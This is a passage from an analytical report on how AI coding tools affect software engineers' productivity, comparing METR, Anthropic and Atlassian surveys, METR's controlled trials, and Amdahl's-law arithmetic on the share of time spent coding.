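The inequality depends on people knowing how much AI speeds up each task and dividing their time to produce the most value. Suppose the engineer in METR's first example likes working with an agent so much that they spend seven hours on pull requests and one on documents, finishing 14 pull requests and one document. Uplift on new tasks rises to 88%, but the value of the day is √14, or 3.74, which is 6% less than before AI. Value uplift is then below uplift on old tasks, which is still 33%. Kwa thinks something like this may happen at Anthropic to some extent, because writing code has become more fun.

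A mistaken belief can also reverse the order of the two speed measures. If the engineer wrongly thinks that AI helps more with documents, and spends six hours on them and two on pull requests, the engineer produces six documents and four pull requests that day. Uplift on new tasks is then 25%, below the 33% for old tasks, and value rises by only 22%. Such mistakes are plausible, since developers in an early 2025 METR trial overestimated AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points on average.

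Even well-informed engineers may have reasons not to maximise today's output. For example, someone learning to use a new agent may accept a slow month in order to work faster later. METR also notes that there is no single correct way to divide work into tasks. If an agent writes the saved basket feature with three times as many tests as a person would have, the extra tests could count as a new task or as part of the old one, and that choice changes the uplift on old tasks.

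The calculation also relies on the assumption that twice as much of everything is worth twice as much. Diewert calls this assumption fairly restrictive for households, and it is doubtful for engineers too, since a team's second dashboard is seldom as useful as its first. Without it, the figure for value uplift depends on whether the comparison starts from the value of the old day or the new one.

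People asked about their productivity don't usually say which measure they have in mind. METR suspects that many estimate how long their current tasks would take without AI, which is uplift on new tasks. It therefore asked about speed and value separately in its own survey, and the median answer was higher for speed. One of the value questions was how many months people would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. This is close to the definition in *Formal Uplift*, and respondents can imagine doing different tasks. The question is also hard to answer, because they have to imagine work that never happened.

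## How large are the gains that engineers report?

The most detailed survey comes from METR, which questioned 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent thought that AI let them finish their tasks three times as fast. When METR asked the same people how much AI had changed the value of their work, the median answers were between 1.4x and 2x. Other surveys report anything from hardly any gain to four times the output. Much of that range comes from differences in the surveys' questions, respondents and dates, though engineers also disagree about AI.

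### METR's survey of technical workers

Only 87 of the 349 respondents were software engineers. The rest included 129 academics and PhD students, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers, so the medians describe people who program as part of technical work more than they describe software engineers. Respondents had been programming for 12 years on average, but had used AI to program for 19 months and coding agents for only seven months. Half regularly used Claude Code.

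To measure speed, METR asked, in essence, how long respondents' tasks would have taken without AI. It described value as whatever the respondent, their team or their leadership would find valuable, and asked about it in three ways. One question was how many months equally valuable work would have taken without AI. Another was, if the team had to replace the respondent with people who had the same skills and knowledge but no AI, "how many copies of you would it need to hire?" The third was what fraction of the value the respondent could have produced without AI.

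The questions about months and fractions should get equivalent answers. Someone who would need two months to match last month's work should also say that they could have produced half the value. But the answers differed noticeably, which surprised METR. METR had also expected the question about copies to get higher numbers, because several people sharing one person's work lose time coordinating. The numbers were not clearly higher. At least part of the spread from 1.4x to 2x is therefore an effect of phrasing, and gains of 40% and 100% are both fair summaries of what these people believed in the same month.

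Because of task substitution, speed uplift should exceed value uplift, but METR had expected a wider gap than it found. The gap may be smaller because respondents were still thinking partly about speed when they answered the value questions, which METR considers common. If so, even the value figures are too high. The 3x median is also the least stable, because it can change with how strictly METR filters out careless answers.

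METR asked one of the value questions about three dates, and the median answers were 1.3x for March 2025, 2x for March 2026 and a forecast of 2.5x for March 2027. The 2025 figure is close to the speedup that developers in METR's trial of that period believed they had, which was a large overestimate. These respondents therefore remember 2025 much as other developers described it at the time, which suggests that their memory is reliable but not that their estimates are accurate.

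Respondents who used AI more, had more experience with it, or used Claude Code or Codex reported larger gains in value, as did people at startups. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. They know about METR's earlier findings on overestimation, and may have corrected their estimates for it, or overcorrected. They may also do different work, or have less freedom to switch to tasks that AI speeds up. METR leans weakly towards thinking its staff's estimates are closer to the truth. Staff also replied at a much higher rate than the strangers METR emailed, so enthusiasm had less influence on who took part.

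METR then looked closely at the seven people who had answered 10x or more to at least two of the value questions. Two had public work that METR could inspect, and METR is confident that both overstated their gains. Two others described agents doing things that METR doubted agents could do. One seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, though METR thought the gain was more in quantity than in value. The remaining two gave too little detail to judge. None of the seven clearly justified a tenfold claim, but they are too few to show how accurate the other 342 people's answers were.

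The survey's main weakness is its selection of respondents. METR found most of them through GitHub, academic directories, X and its staff's professional contacts, and only about 2% of the people it emailed replied. It paid about 70% of participants an average of $200. Payment may have attracted some people with no strong opinion about AI, but with so few replies, people who were curious or enthusiastic about it could still dominate the sample. Many people also complained that the long questionnaire was tiring. METR removed 10 of the original 359 respondents for inconsistent or impossible answers. The most common fault was dividing working time into parts that added up to more than was possible, and only about a third of respondents had no anomalies.

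METR recommends that future surveys ask managers or productivity researchers, who might give more grounded answers than engineers. Other surveys suggest that managers may not be reliable judges either. The Pragmatic Engineer's *AI Tooling for Software Engineers in 2026* (2026), a newsletter's survey of its readers, found that leaders were more positive about AI than engineers. Atlassian (2024), which sells project-management software, found that leaders considered AI the most effective way to improve productivity, while two in three developers had not yet noticed a significant gain. Managers see more of a team's results, but they may also have approved the budget for the tools, which could bias their answers.

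### What engineers would give up to keep AI

People who believe AI doubles the value of their work should be willing to give up a lot to keep it. METR's median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for one month. This happens to match the lowest of METR's medians, since someone whose work is 1.4 times as valuable with AI would lose 29% of that value without it.

The match may well be luck. METR didn't ask for salaries but had an AI model estimate them from each person's employer and location. Some respondents offered to give up more than their entire estimated pay. Employers also receive most of the extra value, so the pay an employee would give up is a poor measure of it. METR calls the evidence weak. In a future survey, it would like to take AI away from some respondents for a month so that their answers have consequences.

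Employers spend far less on AI than 29% of an engineer's salary. *The impact of AI on software engineers in 2026* (Orosz and Nilsson, 2026), a survey of more than 900 readers of the same newsletter, found that companies typically paid $100 to $200 a month for each engineer's tools. For an engineer earning $10,000 a month, 29% would be $2,900. The low price doesn't prove that the tools are worth little, and experienced leaders in the survey suspected that vendors were selling at a loss to win customers. But some European companies would not approve even $30 to $50 a month, and the chief executive of a ten-person startup questioned £25. Executives would be unlikely to object to such sums if they believed that AI had doubled the value of their engineers' work.

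Hale (2026) reports in *A shockingly high number of developers say they would pick unlimited AI* that many developers say they would choose unlimited AI access over a 10% raise in 2027. Most engineers already have some access, so the choice is between limited and unlimited access. About 30% of Orosz and Nilsson's respondents regularly reached their usage limits, often in the middle of a task, and unlimited access would remove a daily annoyance for them.

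Even so, choosing AI tools over a 10% raise makes little financial sense. On a salary of $100,000, the raise is $10,000 before tax, while a $200-a-month subscription costs $2,400 a year. An engineer could take the raise, buy the subscription and keep most of the difference, unless the employer bans personal tools or the engineer needs far more usage than the subscription allows. The answers are better evidence of how attached developers are to the tools than of what the tools are worth to them. No one who chose AI lost a raise by doing so.

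Developers' refusal of paid work is more convincing evidence. METR (2026) had growing trouble recruiting developers for a trial in which they would do half their tasks without AI, even though it paid $50 an hour and let them choose the tasks. But those who declined may have wanted to avoid tedium as much as lost output.

### Anthropic's own engineers

In Anthropic's August 2025 survey of 132 of its staff, respondents said on average that AI made them 50% more productive, up from 20% a year earlier, and 14% said they had more than doubled their productivity. They used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28%. Anthropic sells Claude, so it has a commercial interest in showing that Claude makes people productive, and its staff are among the heaviest users of coding agents.

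Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* had eight answers: one for getting less done, one for no significant change, and six bands of gains, the highest being more than 100%. An engineer who produced ten times as much would choose the same band as one who produced slightly more than twice as much, so the average depends on what number Anthropic assigned to the top band. Getting "more done in the same time" could also mean finishing more tasks without producing much more value. METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys report productivity gains on new tasks.

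When Anthropic asked staff about each kind of task, they said they spent slightly less time on most kinds but produced considerably more, with the smallest gains in design and planning. Anthropic sees rough support for the 50% figure in its own records, which show that engineers merged 67% more pull requests per day when its engineering organisation adopted Claude Code. This supports the claim that staff produced more, but doesn't show how valuable the extra work was.

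Of the 132 respondents, 68 answered a post in the company's chat channels and 64 replied to direct messages that Anthropic sent to 207 people. The survey asked for respondents' names, so staff were telling their employer, under their own names, how useful its main product was. Anthropic acknowledges that they may have exaggerated and that their memories of the previous year may be unreliable.

Reported gains grew in 2026. *wunan's shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, cites an Anthropic system card, the document published with a new model, that gave a median uplift of 2x and a mean above 3x among heavy users. A mean so far above the median suggests that a few people gave very large answers. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report drew on a survey of only 16 staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR (2026) concluded that the survey provided little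 evidence about the overall risk, because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them.

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview, then the company's newest model, as they would have without any AI. Redwood Research objects in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that Anthropic has not made clear what the figure measures. This matters to Redwood, an AI safety nonprofit, because it considers staff surveys among the best ways to track how much AI is speeding up research.

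The 4x uplift is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's other evidence. Under Kwa's square-root formula, eight times the code implies an uplift of about 2.8x if AI helps only with coding. To reach 4x, AI would also have to double the speed of researchers' other work, since √8 × √2 = 4. Anthropic also says the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the true gain.

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview also stated that AI was "well short of" doubling the overall pace of the company's progress. Individual researchers could gain more than the company does, because progress also depends on computing power. Kwa cites a formula by Ryan Greenblatt in which the company's speed-up from labour alone is the researchers' uplift raised to the power 0.55. Under that formula, an uplift of about 3.5x would double the pace, and 4x would multiply it by 2.1. If the formula is roughly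 right, the median researcher in the poll was reporting a larger gain than the one in their contribution to research, most likely the gain in the volume of their output.

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought that AI's help explained much of the speedup (reported in Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimate also covers the whole company after several more months of progress, so it can't confirm what 130 people believed about their own gains in March.

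### Why Atlassian's figure fell

In Atlassian's surveys, the share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% in 2025 to 26% in 2026, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). Only 28% noticed less friction in their work than before AI.

The two years may not be comparable. For the *State of Developer Experience Report 2025* (2025), Atlassian and the polling firm Wakefield Research surveyed 3,500 developers and managers in six countries and asked about time saved across the whole working week, not only on coding. A different mix of countries or jobs in 2026, or a change to the question, could have changed the result. The difference in wording between Atlassian's "more than 10 hours" in 2025 and InfoQ's "ten or more" in 2026 could not explain the fall, because the 2026 phrase is slightly broader.

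The 2025 figure was probably too high. In Atlassian's *Reimagining software development around an AI-native SDLC*, the share of developers who saved any time with AI rose from 38% in 2024 to 99% in 2025. Yet only 79% of respondents to Stack Overflow's 2025 survey even used AI tools. Atlassian must have reached an unusual group or asked in a way that made almost everyone say yes. Either problem could also have inflated the 68%.

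Some of the fall could still be real, because engineers may spend more of the time they save correcting what AI produces. In the 2026 results, engineering leaders reported spending more time managing and correcting AI output than developers did. *‘Speeding up coding alone won’t translate into business outcomes’* (Harris, 2026) attributes the lost savings to friction elsewhere in the workflow. That conclusion is also convenient for Atlassian, which sells planning and review tools as well as Rovo Dev, an AI coding product.

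Engineers can also save fewer hours while becoming more productive. Suppose an engineer used to finish a week's work in 30 hours with AI, leaving ten free. A year later, the team expects more and the engineer fills all 40 hours with AI-assisted work. The engineer produces more but may feel that AI saves no time. Anthropic's staff similarly reported spending slightly less time on most kinds of task and producing much more. After a year or two with AI, some people may also be comparing their week with last year's instead of one before AI.

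Much of the drop is probably due to an inflated figure for 2025, though no single explanation seems sufficient. A collapse in AI's usefulness is the least likely explanation, because over the same year the use of agents rose steeply and METR's respondents reported larger gains than before.

### Engineers who report little or no gain

In Atlassian's 2026 survey, 26% of developers said they saved at least ten hours a week. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found that half of the tech workers it surveyed used large language models for two hours a week or less. Workers expected only a modest drop in productivity without the models, which they used more for searching, explaining and writing than for specialised technical work. Rethink Priorities suggests that part of the benefit is lower mental effort, which an engineer could value without producing more.

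Even at Anthropic, some staff said that certain tasks took them much longer with Claude. Most said this was because they had to debug and clean up Claude's code, or work to understand code they had not written. Others took longer because they tested more thoroughly or kept going on problems they would once have abandoned, so the extra time was not always a loss. One engineer didn't use Claude for anything that would take less than ten minutes by hand. Another knew the team's code so well that explaining it to Claude took longer than doing the work. An engineer who mostly makes short fixes in familiar code could accurately report almost no gain, even with the best agent available.

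Orosz and Nilsson think the gain also depends on the type of engineer. They divided their respondents into "builders", who care most about quality and design, "shippers", who care most about getting features to users, and "coasters", who do what they are told without much concern for quality. Builders said AI had made large mechanical changes easy, such as moving a project to a new framework or raising its test coverage. But they also lost the most time to reviewing colleagues' careless AI code and fixing its faults. Shippers were the most enthusiastic and did most of the public promotion of AI. Coasters learned faster with AI but also produced more poor code.

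These groups are Orosz and Nilsson's interpretation of written answers, and the survey gives no average gain for each group. Most questions in The Pragmatic Engineer's questionnaire were optional, so people probably skipped those they had little to say about. Still, the pattern shows a problem with every survey of individual gains. If a shipper finishes a feature two days sooner and a builder spends one of those days repairing it, the shipper will report a gain of two days. The survey might not record the builder's lost day, because a question about what AI does for one's own work doesn't clearly cover problems caused by other people's use of AI.

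### How the surveys compare

The table shows how differently the surveys put the question.

| Survey | When | Who answered | What the question measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | February to April 2026 | 349 technical workers, a quarter of them software engineers | Speed on current tasks | 3x (median) |
| METR | The same | The same | Value of work | 1.4x to 2x (medians) |
| Anthropic | August 2025 | 132 of its engineers and researchers | Amount done in the same time | 1.5x (mean) |
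| Anthropic | March 2026 | 130 staff from its research teams | Output compared with having no AI | 4x (median) |
| Atlassian | 2025 | 3,500 developers and managers | Hours saved per week | 68% saved more than ten |
| Atlassian, as reported by InfoQ | 2026 | Developers | Hours saved per week | 26% saved ten or more |
| Orosz and Nilsson | Early 2026 | More than 900 newsletter readers | Experiences with AI tools | No average |

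METR's survey shows the effect of the question most clearly, because the same people gave both the 3x and the 1.4x to 2x figures. Asking about hours saved also makes Atlassian's results look smaller than they are. An engineer who does 50 hours' work in 40 has saved ten hours, an uplift of 1.25x. At METR's median speed uplift of 3x, a 40-hour week would contain 120 hours' work, a saving of 80 hours. Few people would describe it that way, so Atlassian's answers can't be converted into METR's with any confidence.

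Some of the remaining difference between the estimates comes from the dates they cover. METR's respondents put their gain in value at 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x a year later. Anthropic's figure rose from 1.5x to 4x in seven months. Its staff had a much stronger model by then, but Anthropic had also replaced a scale that ended at "more than 100%" with an open-ended estimate, reported a median instead of a mean, and polled only research teams. These changes make it impossible to tell how much of the increase came from the model.

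The choice of respondents raises the reported gains in some surveys and lowers them in others. METR's and Anthropic's samples consist largely of people who use the newest tools heavily, and METR found that heavier users report larger gains. Rethink Priorities surveyed many people who hardly used AI. Software engineers in ordinary companies probably fall between these groups, so their typical estimate in early 2026 would be more than no gain but less than METR's 2x in value.

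## Do engineers judge their own speed correctly?

Every figure in those surveys depends on engineers' estimates of how long their work would have taken without AI. METR tested such estimates in early 2025 by having experienced developers do some of their tasks with AI and some without. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers believed afterwards that AI had cut their time by 20%. The tools have improved so much since then that the slowdown no longer applies, but the misjudgement still matters because the 2026 surveys rely on the same kind of estimate.

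### The trial of early 2025

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who regularly worked on large open-source projects. On average, the developers had five years' experience with their project, and the projects had 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour.

Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether the developer could use AI for each task. Fixing the list beforehand stopped developers from switching to tasks that suited AI, which could have inflated the result. When METR allowed AI, developers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

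The developers completed 246 tasks that took two hours on average, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. They recorded their screens and noted the time they spent on each task, including time spent on changes a reviewer asked for. Code review on these projects is strict, so a developer who submitted careless AI code would usually have had to spend more time fixing it.

### How METR computed the gap

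The tasks with AI took 34% longer on a simple comparison of averages. But by chance they were also slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with a regression, a statistical method that separates the influence of several factors on a result:

log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + ε

T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε is the variation that the other terms don't explain. Because the equation uses logarithms, e^β is the ratio of the time with AI allowed to the time without it, for tasks the developer expected to be equally long. The ratio was 1.19, so tasks took 19% longer with AI allowed. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that fit the data, ran from 2% to 39% longer.

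Becker and colleagues divided developers' average forecast time with AI by their average forecast time without it, which gave a time saving of 24%. In an exit survey, each developer estimated AI's effect on their speed over the whole study as one number, where 2 meant twice as fast and 0.5 meant half as fast. The average of these estimates, which gave more weight to developers who had completed more tasks, was a time saving of 20%.

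A task that takes 100 minutes without AI would take 76 minutes with it according to the developers' forecasts and 80 according to their later estimates, but the measured slowdown means it would take 119. The developers believed AI made them 1.25 times as fast when they actually worked at 0.84 times their usual speed, so they overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5. Economists and machine-learning experts were further off, predicting time savings of 39% and 38%.

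The 19% slowdown was also based on self-reports, since the developers recorded their own times, but these records were accurate. On the tasks with usable screen recordings, the slowdown was 25% by the length of the recordings and 24% by the developers' figures. The developers knew how long each task had taken but misjudged how long it would have taken under the other condition (with or without AI), which they never observed.

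The engineers were also good at comparing tasks. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. AI did not slow them down on tasks where they had forecast that it would save at least a third of the time, and the less they had expected from it, the worse it did. So engineers' judgments about which tasks AI helps with more deserve more trust than their estimates of how much it helps.

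### Why the work took longer

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. These included the developers' familiarity with their projects and the projects' size and age. AI slowed developers more on the kinds of task they knew best. The AI was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and one spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before deleting the result and doing the work by hand. The AI also lacked knowledge that nobody had written down, such as which odd-looking line had to stay because an older version depended on it.

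The fifth explanation is the misjudgement itself. The developers kept using AI partly because they thought it was helping. They didn't have to use it, so anyone who noticed that it was slowing them down could have stopped.

METR found evidence against six other explanations, most of them possible problems with the experiment. Developers who used similar editors for tasks with and without AI still lost time. There were only three instances of a developer using AI in 54 recordings of tasks where it wasn't allowed. Different statistical methods gave similar results, and the most extreme assumptions about missing review times changed the slowdown only to 14% or 23%.

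The evidence was mixed for the remaining ten, including the developers' inexperience with the tools. Only 44% had used Cursor before, but the slowdown did not shrink over their first 50 hours with it. The one developer who had reported more than 50 hours was faster with AI, which suggested that practice helps. After publication, a second developer told METR that they had misreported their experience and had started with more than 100 hours. AI had slowed this developer down, and including both developers reduces the speedup from about 25% to roughly zero.

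Ease, another of the ten, might explain why the developers misjudged their speed. After the study, 69% kept using Cursor. One said that work with AI "felt like less effort", though another noticed no difference. In the recordings, developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it prompting, waiting, reviewing and doing nothing visible. These activities may be less tiring and so seem shorter, but the trial did not test this.

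Engineers can also underestimate how much AI speeds them up. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) compares METR's result with an earlier trial of GitHub Copilot, in which freelance developers wrote a small, self-contained program. Those with Copilot finished in 56% less time, making them about 2.3 times as fast, but they estimated their gain at only about 35%. The two groups' estimates were similar even though their results were opposite. With only two trials, this could be a coincidence, but it could also happen because people who don't know how long a task would have taken without AI guess a modest gain that sounds reasonable.

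### The second experiment

METR began a new experiment in August 2025, when coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex were spreading among open-source developers. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., February 2026) reports the results. In the experiment, 57 developers worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 projects. Ten had taken part in the earlier trial, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects, some of them smaller and newer.

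| Developers | Period | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 in the original trial | February to June 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the same developers | From August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers | From August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A minus sign means tasks took less time with AI. Both later intervals include zero, so on these figures alone AI might have made no difference. In *METR’s developer productivity research*, Bowley (2026) objected to posts that presented the result as an 18% productivity boost. The 18% figure covers only the ten returning developers, and METR itself called the data unreliable.

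Recruiting was hard for METR (2026) because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. One developer compared working without it to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber. If the developers who refuse to take part are the ones AI helps most, the experiment underestimates the speedup.

Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part told METR that they had not submitted certain tasks because they didn't want to do them by hand. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but two hours with AI. Leaving out even one such task can greatly lower the measured saving. Suppose a developer has nine two-hour tasks on which AI saves 5%, and one 20-hour task that AI reduces to two hours. If the developer submits only the nine, METR measures a saving of 5%. All ten together would take 38 hours by hand and about 19 with AI, a saving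 of about half.

This bias also hides speedup, but how much depends on the measure. If the developer would never have spent 20 hours on the tenth task, it is a Cadillac task, and leaving it out hides much less than 18 hours' worth of value.

METR had also cut participants' pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made giving up AI harder to justify. The lower rate probably kept away more enthusiasts and more of the tasks they most wanted to use AI for, again making the speedup look too small. It also makes the rise in refusals harder to interpret, since part of that rise came from the pay cut and not from better tools.

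Timing is a separate problem that could bias the result either way. When a developer works on something else while an agent runs, it isn't obvious how much time to record for the agent's task. Recording the whole period makes AI look too slow, because it includes time spent on the other task. Recording only the minutes spent prompting and checking makes AI look too fast, because it leaves out the time lost switching between tasks.

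Some developers did not finish all the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none. If they dropped the slowest tasks, the remaining tasks make working without AI look faster than it is. Others said the finished work differed with AI, for instance in how many tests it had. Extra tests would make AI look slower for the same output, and poorer code would make it look faster.

METR concludes that the measured speedup is probably a lower bound. It thinks AI helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers the data very weak evidence of how much more.

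*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) used the published data to estimate how large the hidden effect might be. Across all 57 developers, tasks took 6% less time with AI. The saving was 12% on tasks where developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest, so developers again identified the tasks that gained more. The largest estimate for any one developer was 25%. Assuming that half of the tasks and developers were missing, and that the missing half resembled the best cases in the data, TFD estimated a saving of about 20%.

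TFD chose values that favour a large speedup and doesn't offer the 20% as a best guess. Its assumption that half the tasks are missing is probably too high, because METR's 30% to 50% is the share of developers who withheld some tasks, and METR thinks only a minority of tasks are missing. But nothing in the data resembles a 20-hour task done in two hours, so TFD may underestimate the speedup on the missing tasks. The dataset can't show which error is larger.

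### An estimate from transcripts

Because an experiment needs people who will work without AI, METR has also looked for evidence that doesn't require them. It analyzed 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions by seven of its staff and estimated their time savings at between 1.5x and 13x. A language model read a summary of each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the same successful results by hand. The researcher who ran the analysis divided that estimate by the time the person had spent, counting every ten-minute period in which they typed at least one message. Each period counted once, however many agents were running, which avoids the timing problem in the experiment.

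The researcher treats these figures as a soft upper bound on the gain, for several reasons:

- Staff used AI for some tasks that they would not otherwise have done.
- The transcripts leave out work without AI. Someone who is four times as fast for four hours and then spends four hours in meetings has an uplift of 2.5x for the day.
- Staff specialise, so they would have done their own tasks faster than the general engineer whom the model had in mind.
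- The model was generous. When staff estimated the time by hand for 34 transcripts, the model's figure was usually higher, typically within two to three times theirs.

The method of counting time could also inflate the saving. It may leave out half an hour that an engineer spends reading an agent's code without typing, although such reading is a large part of the job.

The person with the 13x figure averaged at least 2.3 main agent sessions at once, against 1.05 to 1.5 for the others. Running agents in parallel could well save time, and METR's trials would not have captured that gain because developers did one task at a time. Parallel agents also make it easy to start work of little value, so the 13x figure may reflect the amount of work more than its value.

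For a few days the researcher also asked several staff how many times faster Claude Code had made them. Every answer was below the transcript estimate, most of them well below. The 2025 trial found the reverse, but the transcript estimate was itself too high, so the staff may have been close to right.

### Trials with newer tools

Few controlled trials have used the tools of 2026. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills*, published in January 2026, came too early to include them. It assigned 52 developers to learn a new programming library with or without AI. According to PPC Land, those with AI finished only marginally faster and scored 50% on a quiz about what they had just used, compared with 67% for those who coded by hand.

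*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), published in July, reports a trial that used an older model, GPT-4.1. In the trial, 54 computer science students built a variant of tic-tac-toe, some with an agent that edited the code and others with a chatbot that gave only short generic examples. Those with the agent finished faster and more accurately but understood their own code much less well. Most of their advantage disappeared when everyone then had to add features without the agent. The students reported weaker understanding with the agent but still preferred it because it was quick and easy.

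Measured time savings can also come from careless checking. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) models a worker who checks an AI's output for errors but underestimates its error rate by a factor of m. If κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there, the worker stops checking κ × ln m minutes too early, and the extra errors that get through do damage equivalent to losing κ × (m − 1) minutes. With κ at 20 minutes and m at 2, the worker seems to save 14 minutes but causes 20 minutes' worth of damage, a net loss of six. An engineer who reports the 14 minutes is right about the time saved but overlooks the damage. METR's developers had strict reviewers to catch many of these errors, but many employers don't have such reviewers.

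*Beyond the Commit* (Chen, He and Williams, 2026) collected 2,989 survey responses from developers at the bank BNY Mellon, who disagreed about how useful AI was. In 11 interviews, the researchers identified six aspects of productivity. Some of these matter only in the long term, so a single estimate of time saved could hardly cover them all.

The trial closest to current working conditions took place in August 2026. Bennett and colleagues (2026), in *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, registered a one-day experiment with employees of a large Indian IT firm. They randomly assigned 6,806 people to no AI, GitHub Copilot with Claude's smallest model, or Copilot with its stronger models as well, and expected about 5,000 to attend. Participants had two blocks of three and a half hours, each with seven tasks in an application whose code had never been public. Hidden tests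 scored their work. The registry entry does not report any results.

The design avoids much of what went wrong for METR. The researchers set the tasks, so participants couldn't withhold any, and they learned whether they had AI only when they logged in. But a task that someone doesn't submit scores zero, so people who leave when they find they have no AI would make AI look better than it is. The researchers also removed every task that the strongest model could solve at the first attempt, which makes AI look worse. The conditions differ greatly from METR's, because participants spent a day on unfamiliar code, while METR's developers misjudged their speed on projects they had known for years.

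### What a self-report is good for

Self-reports are a reasonable guide to whether AI tools speed engineers up only when the reported gain is large. Developers in METR's trial overestimated their speed by a factor of 1.5. Those in the Copilot trial underestimated theirs by a factor of 1.5 to 1.7, depending on whether their 35% estimate meant time saved or extra output. If errors of that size are typical, the 3x speedup reported in METR's 2026 survey would still be 2x after correcting for overconfidence, but a reported gain of 1.4x would disappear. These factors come from group averages in two trials, and any one engineer could be much further off.

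Other evidence mostly agrees on the direction of the effect. In *Evolving with AI* (2026), 82.3% of respondents said that AI coding tools had increased their productivity, and logs showed that AI users typed 587 more characters each month than the month before, compared with 75 more for non-users. However, typing more doesn't necessarily mean producing more, and people who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, 2026), a review of research on AI coding assistants, found that reported effects are often positive, but that this pattern is stronger for perceptions than for objective measures.

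Engineers are worst at judging how much faster AI makes them, and the longer they have worked with AI, the less they remember of working without it. Averaging more answers doesn't help if most people err in the same direction, as the developers in METR's first trial did.

Self-reports may be more accurate about change over time than about the level at any one time, since an error that stays constant cancels out. In METR's survey, reported value rose from 1.3x to 2x within a year, a factor of about 1.5. The ten returning developers went from taking 19% longer with AI to taking 18% less time, a factor of 1.45, if the original trial's average is a fair starting point for them. The closeness of the two figures is partly luck, because one is about value and the other about time, the people and months differ, and METR's later measurement is probably too low. Still, both suggest that AI's help grew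 by roughly half within a year, even though the people who reported the growth were poor judges of the starting level.

This works only if the error stays constant, and it may not. METR's staff may already have lowered their answers because they know the 2025 result. As more engineers hear of it, they may do the same, and reported gains could stop rising while real gains kept growing.

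## Does faster coding lead to more finished software?

An engineer can correctly report coding twice as fast even though the team releases hardly any more software. A feature reaches customers only after someone has decided what it should do, reviewed the code and released it. The team's gain depends on how much of its time was spent coding and whether the other stages can keep up.

### The arithmetic of a small share

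Atlassian's *The State of Developer Experience in 2025* (2025) puts writing code at 16% of a developer's time, or 6.4 hours of a 40-hour week. If AI makes coding three times as fast, those hours shrink to about 2.1, and the same week's work takes 35.7 hours. The engineer can then do 1.12 times as much in a full week. Even if coding took no time at all, the other 33.6 hours would remain and output could rise to only 1.19 times its old level. The general formula, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law, is:

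gain = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of time that coding took without AI, and s is how many times faster AI makes coding. The result is METR's uplift on old tasks, so it leaves out any gain from task substitution. It is correct only if the other 84% of the week takes as long as before.

The 16% is uncertain. Atlassian took it from a survey by the market research firm IDC, which asked developers how they divided a typical month. *Developers spend only 16% of their working time on coding* (Danshyna, 2025) reports that the answers describe 2024. Most developers in Stack Overflow's survey were already using AI by then, so coding may have taken a larger share before. Other estimates differ because researchers define coding differently. *Time Warp* (2025), a survey of Microsoft developers, found that coding took about 11% of the week, so tripling coding speed would give an overall gain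 of only 1.08x. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) cites an estimate of more than 60%, which includes debugging and refactoring. At 60%, tripling coding speed would give 1.67x.

The broader definition suits coding agents better, since they also run tests, fix errors, write documentation and search the project. If an agent doubles the speed of tasks that fill half the week, the overall gain is 1.33x, more than if writing code took no time at all. Respondents to Atlassian's 2025 survey who reported saving more than ten hours a week must have had help with these other tasks, if their answers were even roughly right, because writing code takes only 6.4 hours a week.

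Agents can also make other tasks take longer. The Microsoft developers spent about 5% of their time on pull requests and code review. If AI tripled their coding speed but the extra code doubled their review time, the overall speedup would fall from 1.08x to 1.02x. Whether this happens can't be predicted from the formula and has to be checked against records of work.

### How much more code

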